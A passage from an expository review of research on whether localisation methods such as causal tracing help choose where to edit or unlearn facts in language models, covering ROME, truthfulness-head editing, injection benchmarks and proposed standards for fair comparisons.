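Hase and colleagues then edited each fact with ROME in nine different layers, one layer at a time. They measured success by how far the probability of the new answer rose towards 1:

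rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

For example, an edit that raises the new answer from 2 to 90 per cent scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

At layer 6, ROME's default in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so facts with a stronger tracing effect at that layer were, if anything, slightly harder to edit there. In most layers the correlation was close to zero. In a regression over all the edits, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in rewrite scores, and tracing effects alone explained 1.6 per cent. Together they explained 94.8 per cent.

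ROME's average rewrite score was above 96 per cent in every tested layer except the last, so the 94.7 per cent probably reflects little more than the failure of edits in the last layer. Nearly all the other edits succeed, which leaves little variance for tracing to explain. The ROME result would therefore be weak evidence by itself.

Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including goals chosen to resemble causal tracing more closely. The table shows the percentage of variance explained for ROME and for fine-tuning five adjacent layers with a limit on weight changes.

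| Goal of the edit | ROME, layer alone | ROME, layer and tracing | Fine-tuning, layer alone | Fine-tuning, layer and tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error Injection: give a new, false answer | 94.7 | 94.8 | 77.5 | 77.7 |
| Tracing Reversal: give the answer the model gives when the subject is noised | 29.4 | 31.0 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Fact Erasure: make the true answer less likely | 85.7 | 85.8 | 69.8 | 70.0 |
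| Fact Amplification: make the true answer more likely | 88.0 | 88.0 | 42.4 | 43.6 |
| Fact Forcing: give the true answer although the subject is noised | 42.2 | 42.5 | 63.4 | 66.6 |

In several of these cases, the choice of layer leaves much of the variance unexplained, yet tracing adds almost nothing. Fact Forcing with fine-tuning is a partial exception. Tracing explained a further 3.2 points of variance, about 9 per cent of what the layer had left unexplained. Fact Forcing has no practical use, but it has the same input and goal as causal tracing. Fact Amplification has the same target but a clean prompt, and its gain was smaller, which suggests that the relation between tracing and edit success comes from the noised input. Even for Fact Forcing, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

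The conclusion also held on a second dataset, in GPT-2 XL, and when Hase and colleagues located facts by zeroing layer outputs instead of restoring them. They also repeated the ROME analysis on 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, in case the result arose because most facts are spread so widely that any layer contains part of them. Tracing raised the explained variance only from 92.7 to 92.9 per cent.

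Editors also care about how an edit affects other prompts. For rewordings of the edited prompt, the choice of layer explained 27.9 per cent of the variance in ROME's results, and adding the tracing results raised this to 30.3 per cent. For prompts about other subjects, layer and tracing together explained only 1.5 per cent, so neither helped much in predicting whether an edit would spill over to them. Edits to later layers generally scored better on a rough measure of whether the model still describes the subject as it did before, while edits to earlier layers scored better on most of the other measures, so there may be no single best layer to edit, even for one fact.

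These experiments compared whole layers in models of up to six billion parameters, using short English prompts. They do not show that a ranking of neurons is equally uninformative about where to edit.

### Why an edit can work where the fact is not

Causal tracing restores an activation the model computed itself, but an editor can write a vector the model would never have computed. Suppose four feed-forward layers add 0, 4, 1 and 0 to the margin of "Paris" over "Rome", and nothing else affects it. The clean margin is then 5. If noise removes all four contributions, restoring layer 2 recovers 4 of the 5 points, and restoring layer 4 recovers none.

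If an editor adds a vector worth −6 to any one layer's output, the margin becomes −1 and the model answers "Rome". The edit works even in layer 4, where tracing found nothing, because the layer's original contribution doesn't enter the calculation.

The location does matter if the editor may only remove what a layer already adds. Removing layer 2's contribution lowers the margin to 1, and removing layer 4's changes nothing. Fact Erasure looks like this kind of removal, but Hase and colleagues erased facts by optimising weights to make the true answer less likely. Such an edit can add an opposing vector without removing the old contribution, which may be why tracing did not help there either.

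Their own explanation is similar. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override what the model has accumulated over five or ten other layers, and that many layers could store a given fact but only some happen to. They also find this puzzling, because swapping a transformer's layers badly damages it, so where information enters the residual stream should matter.

A ROME edit in the last feed-forward layer usually cannot affect the answer, because no later attention layer can carry the change from the subject to the last token. The choice of layer can therefore determine whether an edit works, for reasons unrelated to where the model stores the fact.

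### Whether a successful edit confirms a location

Researchers also reason in the other direction, concluding that a behaviour must be located at a site because an edit there changed it. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested this inference on truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads. They used the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which people often get wrong because of common misconceptions.

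Wang and Veitch started from an existing method that trains a classifier on each attention head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones. The method selects the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers and shifts their outputs towards the average for true answers. Wang and Veitch applied the same procedure to 16 random sets of 16 heads, and it worked much less well. Many researchers would report, without further tests, that the selected heads encode truthfulness.

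Wang and Veitch instead looked for the best possible edit at each site. They trained an edit to favour true answers over false ones and allowed it to act only through the selected heads. An edit at the 16 selected heads worked about as well as the same kind of edit trained across all heads, but edits at random sets of heads often did just as well.

They then edited 24 random heads one at a time, and five of these edits worked as well as editing all the heads. None of those five heads had a very accurate classifier. If the 24 are typical, roughly 200 of the model's heads would each be sufficient alone, but with so small a sample, the number could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 430.

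The first comparison was misleading because it used the same activations both to select the heads and to construct the edit. If a head's output hardly differs between true and false answers, the averages give a poor direction for shifting it, even if a good one exists.

There was a similar contrast when editing neurons. Edits to random neurons failed completely with Dai and colleagues' fixed formula but usually succeeded with FiNE, which learns what to write. We can therefore infer less about the site from a successful edit when the editing method is better.

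Truthfulness is a general tendency, so it may be easier to shift from many places in the model than a single fact would be. The selected heads also had a slight advantage when Wang and Veitch scored the probabilities of fixed answers instead of the model's generated text. The heads may therefore be involved in truthfulness, but the edit's success is not evidence that they are.

### Tests in which the location is known

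Usually nobody knows where a model stores a fact, so there is nothing to check a localisation method against. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (Chang, Thomason and Jia, 2023) addresses this by putting new information into known neurons. Its INJ benchmark (from "inject") uses 156 definitions of things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data had been collected. For each definition, the researchers picked a random 1 or 0.1 per cent of the neurons and trained only those neurons' output weights until the model had memorised the definition. A good localisation method should rank those neurons at the top.

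Chang and colleagues' DEL benchmark (from "delete") uses texts that models memorised in ordinary training, such as licences, poems and postal addresses. They set the top-ranked neurons for one text to zero and measured how much of that text, and of the other memorised texts, the model could still complete. Zeroing a neuron can only remove its contribution, so this kind of deletion, unlike a learned edit, depends on finding the right neurons.

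The table shows results for Pythia-6.9B. The first column is for injection into 1 per cent of neurons. For the other two, Chang and colleagues zeroed 0.5 per cent of the neurons in every layer but the lowest. Those columns show the drop, in percentage points, in the share of tokens predicted correctly.

| Ranking | Injected neurons in the top 1% | Drop on the chosen text | Drop on other memorised texts |
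|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 36.8% | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 39.9% | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 12.8% | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activation × length of output weights | 7.9% | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 1.0% | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Hard Concrete and Slimming, which come from research on shrinking networks, learn a mask over all the neurons together. The mask keeps as few neurons as possible while still letting the model complete the text.

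Every method did far better than chance, so localisation does find some of the relevant neurons. But even the best two, Hard Concrete and Slimming, missed about 60 per cent of the injected neurons. Integrated gradients was more selective, damaging the chosen text 6.6 times as much as the others, compared with about four times for the best two. Related texts tended to fail together, so removing one address also damaged others. Either the methods are imprecise or the model uses some of the same neurons for related texts, and the benchmark cannot distinguish between these explanations.

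In GPT-2 XL, Chang and colleagues also compared removing about 300 neurons spread over 47 layers with removing the same number from a single layer. Spreading them out erased the chosen text much more effectively, except when the single layer was the lowest one, where the removal also badly damaged the other texts. Memorised text therefore seems to depend on many layers, which is another reason to doubt that a one-layer edit replaces the original.

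In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested edits at a known location. They trained OLMo models with one and seven billion parameters on the personal details of invented people, divided into six groups. Training on each group's details could change only a random 5 per cent of the individual weights in most of the network, with no overlap between groups. They then applied unlearning methods, which try to make a model forget chosen information, to three of the groups.

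Boglioni and colleagues scored each method by whether it changed the weights that held the information more than it changed other weights. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best of three existing methods scored 0.515. AlphaEdit was one of the three, but they took its choice of layers to edit from earlier work and did not run causal tracing on their own models, so its result does not directly test causal tracing.

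A simple training method confined to the correct weights scored 0.915. It made the model forget the addresses about as well as the best existing method did, with less damage to the information the model was meant to keep. Boglioni and colleagues then retrained the models on other people's details to see whether the forgotten addresses would resurface, and the model trained with the confined method leaked the fewest. For phone numbers and driving licences, however, an existing method, SimNPO, was just as resistant.

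The experiment shows that knowing the correct location can be very useful, but it probably overstates the benefit in an ordinary model. Its model stored the details to forget and the details to keep in separate weights, so the informed method could change one set without touching the other. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee this separation. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning methods fixed, and found better trade-offs between forgetting and keeping in models whose knowledge was less entangled. The informed method also had a different training objective from its competitors. Running it on a random set of weights of the same size would show how much of its advantage came from the location.

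### The case for editing where facts are looked up

The strongest evidence that location can guide editing comes from Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*. They argue that causal tracing picks out the wrong components because it measures only effects on the output. It may favour components that extract an answer and format it, and editing those would leave the fact available to other prompts. They therefore looked for the feed-forward layers that add the fact to the subject's representation, the step Geva and colleagues call subject enrichment.

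For facts about which sport an athlete plays, classifiers were trained to read the sport from the activations after each layer, and the layers where accuracy rose fastest were selected. For CounterFact, the first step was to identify the components that act directly on the answer, and the second was to find the feed-forward layers that contribute most through those components. Only the selected parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B were then fine-tuned to give new answers for 16 or 64 facts.

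The comparison by Guo and colleagues meets the requirement for equal budgets quite well. The lookup layers, the sites from causal tracing and the random components all had the same number of trainable weights and were trained the same way. In a further test that matched the number of weights each intervention set to zero, the lookup layers again gave more robust results.

The advantage appeared mainly in tests that differed from the training prompt. When Guo and colleagues edited models to change the sports they associated with individual athletes, then asked multiple-choice questions, edits in the lookup layers beat edits at the other sites by more than 40 per cent in giving the new answer. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered up to 63 per cent of the old answers after edits based on causal tracing,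 but only about 20 per cent after edits in the lookup layers.

The differences between sites were less clear on other tasks. When the edit changed every player of one sport to golf, most sites did about equally well. The retraining test distinguished the sites only for the individual athletes, because on each of the other tasks the old answers were similarly easy or hard to recover whichever site was edited. Guo and colleagues also report that a classifier had the most difficulty reading the old sport from the activations after edits in the lookup layers. This is weaker evidence, because they had used the same kind of classifier to choose those layers.

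These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues. Guo and colleagues chose layers for a whole group of facts and judged the edits largely by other question formats and retraining. Hase and colleagues asked whether using each fact's own tracing result improves on a fixed choice of layer, and they judged the edits mainly by the original prompt. Knowing the stage at which a model retrieves a certain kind of fact can be useful even if knowing the tracing peak for a single fact is not.

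In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used controlled experiments to test the common assumption that knowledge can be removed effectively by identifying and changing specific parameters. They concluded that the assumption does not hold.

For neuron-level editors, FiNE's control with random neurons is the closest thing to a comparison at equal budgets. Selecting neurons with FiNE's method instead of at random helped the edit generalise to other names for the subject but did little for locality. FiNE's large lead over ROME in locality is therefore weak evidence for its choice of where to edit.

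Even this control holds constant only the number of neurons, not the size of the change. A random neuron that is nearly inactive on the prompt needs a much larger change to its output weights, and a few locality prompts could easily miss the inputs that activate it.

### Failures that success on one prompt hides

An edit can produce the new answer and still leave the model's knowledge inconsistent. If an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model should also place the tower in Italy but keep its height the same. RippleEdits, a benchmark from 2023, tests both kinds of consequence. In *FaithUn*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025) describe the corresponding problem in unlearning. They call unlearning superficial if it fails to erase connected knowledge that should go, or erases irrelevant knowledge that should stay.

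MQuAKE, another benchmark from 2023, asks questions that combine an edited fact with others. After an edit that changes the capital of Italy to Milan, a model may answer "Milan" when asked for the capital of Italy but "Rome" when asked for the capital of the country where Dante was born.

Such failures matter for choosing where to edit, because a site that works for a direct question can be wrong for a question with two steps. ROME computes its key at the subject's name, but "Italy" does not appear in the question about Dante. The model has to work out the country first, and it may do so in layers above the edited one or at a different token. The pattern of neuron values that triggers the edit would then never arise in the edited layer.

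Models edited with FiNE almost always gave the new answer but usually failed on prompts about its consequences. Choosing neurons by their contribution to the original answer evidently misses some of what depends on the fact.

The located site can also be too broad. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2024) suggests that causal analysis finds the area related to the entity rather than the whole fact. This would help explain why ROME's edit to the Soviet Union's language also changed its capital.

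Repeated edits can also interfere with one another, because ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit write every fact into the same few layers. Such interference would be rare if each fact had its own small site. Suppose each edit shifts the output on an unrelated prompt by a small vector in a random direction. The typical total shift then grows with the square root of the number of edits, so after 2,000 edits it is about 45 times as large as after one. This is a simplification, but it shows how edits that each pass a locality test can together ruin a model. Even AlphaEdit, which is designed to prevent such interference, loses locality over a long series of edits.

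AlphaEdit also had trouble separating similar facts. In Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, stronger settings weakened the model's memory almost equally for the details it was supposed to forget and those it was supposed to keep.

### What a fair test of a location must contain

The researcher should use one set of prompts to choose the site and others to score the edits, as in an ablation test. The researcher should also make clear in advance whether the claim is about single facts, as in Hase and colleagues' experiments, or about a class of facts, as in Guo and colleagues' experiments.

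Next, the researcher edits the same facts at competing sites. Each competitor tests a different explanation for success at the located neurons:

| Competing site | What it would mean if it did equally well |
|---|---|
| Random neurons in the same layers | Any small set of neurons in these layers is sufficient |
| Equally active neurons in the same layers | The neurons only need to be active on the prompt |
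| Neurons located for another fact with the same relation | The site belongs to the relation |
| Neurons located for another fact about the same subject | The site belongs to the subject |
| One fixed set of neurons or layers for all facts | A default choice makes the search unnecessary |

Each site in the comparison should get the same number of trainable weights, the same limit on the size of the change, the same number of training steps, and equal effort in tuning the settings. Hase and colleagues tuned their methods at layer 6 of GPT-J and then used them in all layers, which could favour layer 6. As Wang and Veitch's experiment shows, the comparison should also use the best edit available at each site, since a weak editing method can make an ordinary site look special.

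Edits should be scored on more than the edited prompt, because an edit at almost any site can succeed there. The scoring should also cover generalisation, portability, both kinds of locality, other question formats and other names for the subject. Failed edits tend to leave everything else unchanged, so locality is best compared at equal success rates. If the aim is to remove knowledge, the test should include retraining on related facts. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) also recommends examining the parameters, because behavioural tests alone have limits.

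The analysis should compare the sites fact by fact, and then again after hundreds or thousands of edits to the same model. Averages can mislead, as they did for causal tracing. A layer can be the best choice on average even if the differences between facts don't help predict where to edit each one. Running the procedure on a model with injected facts also helps, because the researcher knows the correct site. If edits at that site do no better than edits elsewhere, more accurate localisation will not improve the editing method. If they do better but edits at the located site do not, the problem is the localisation method.
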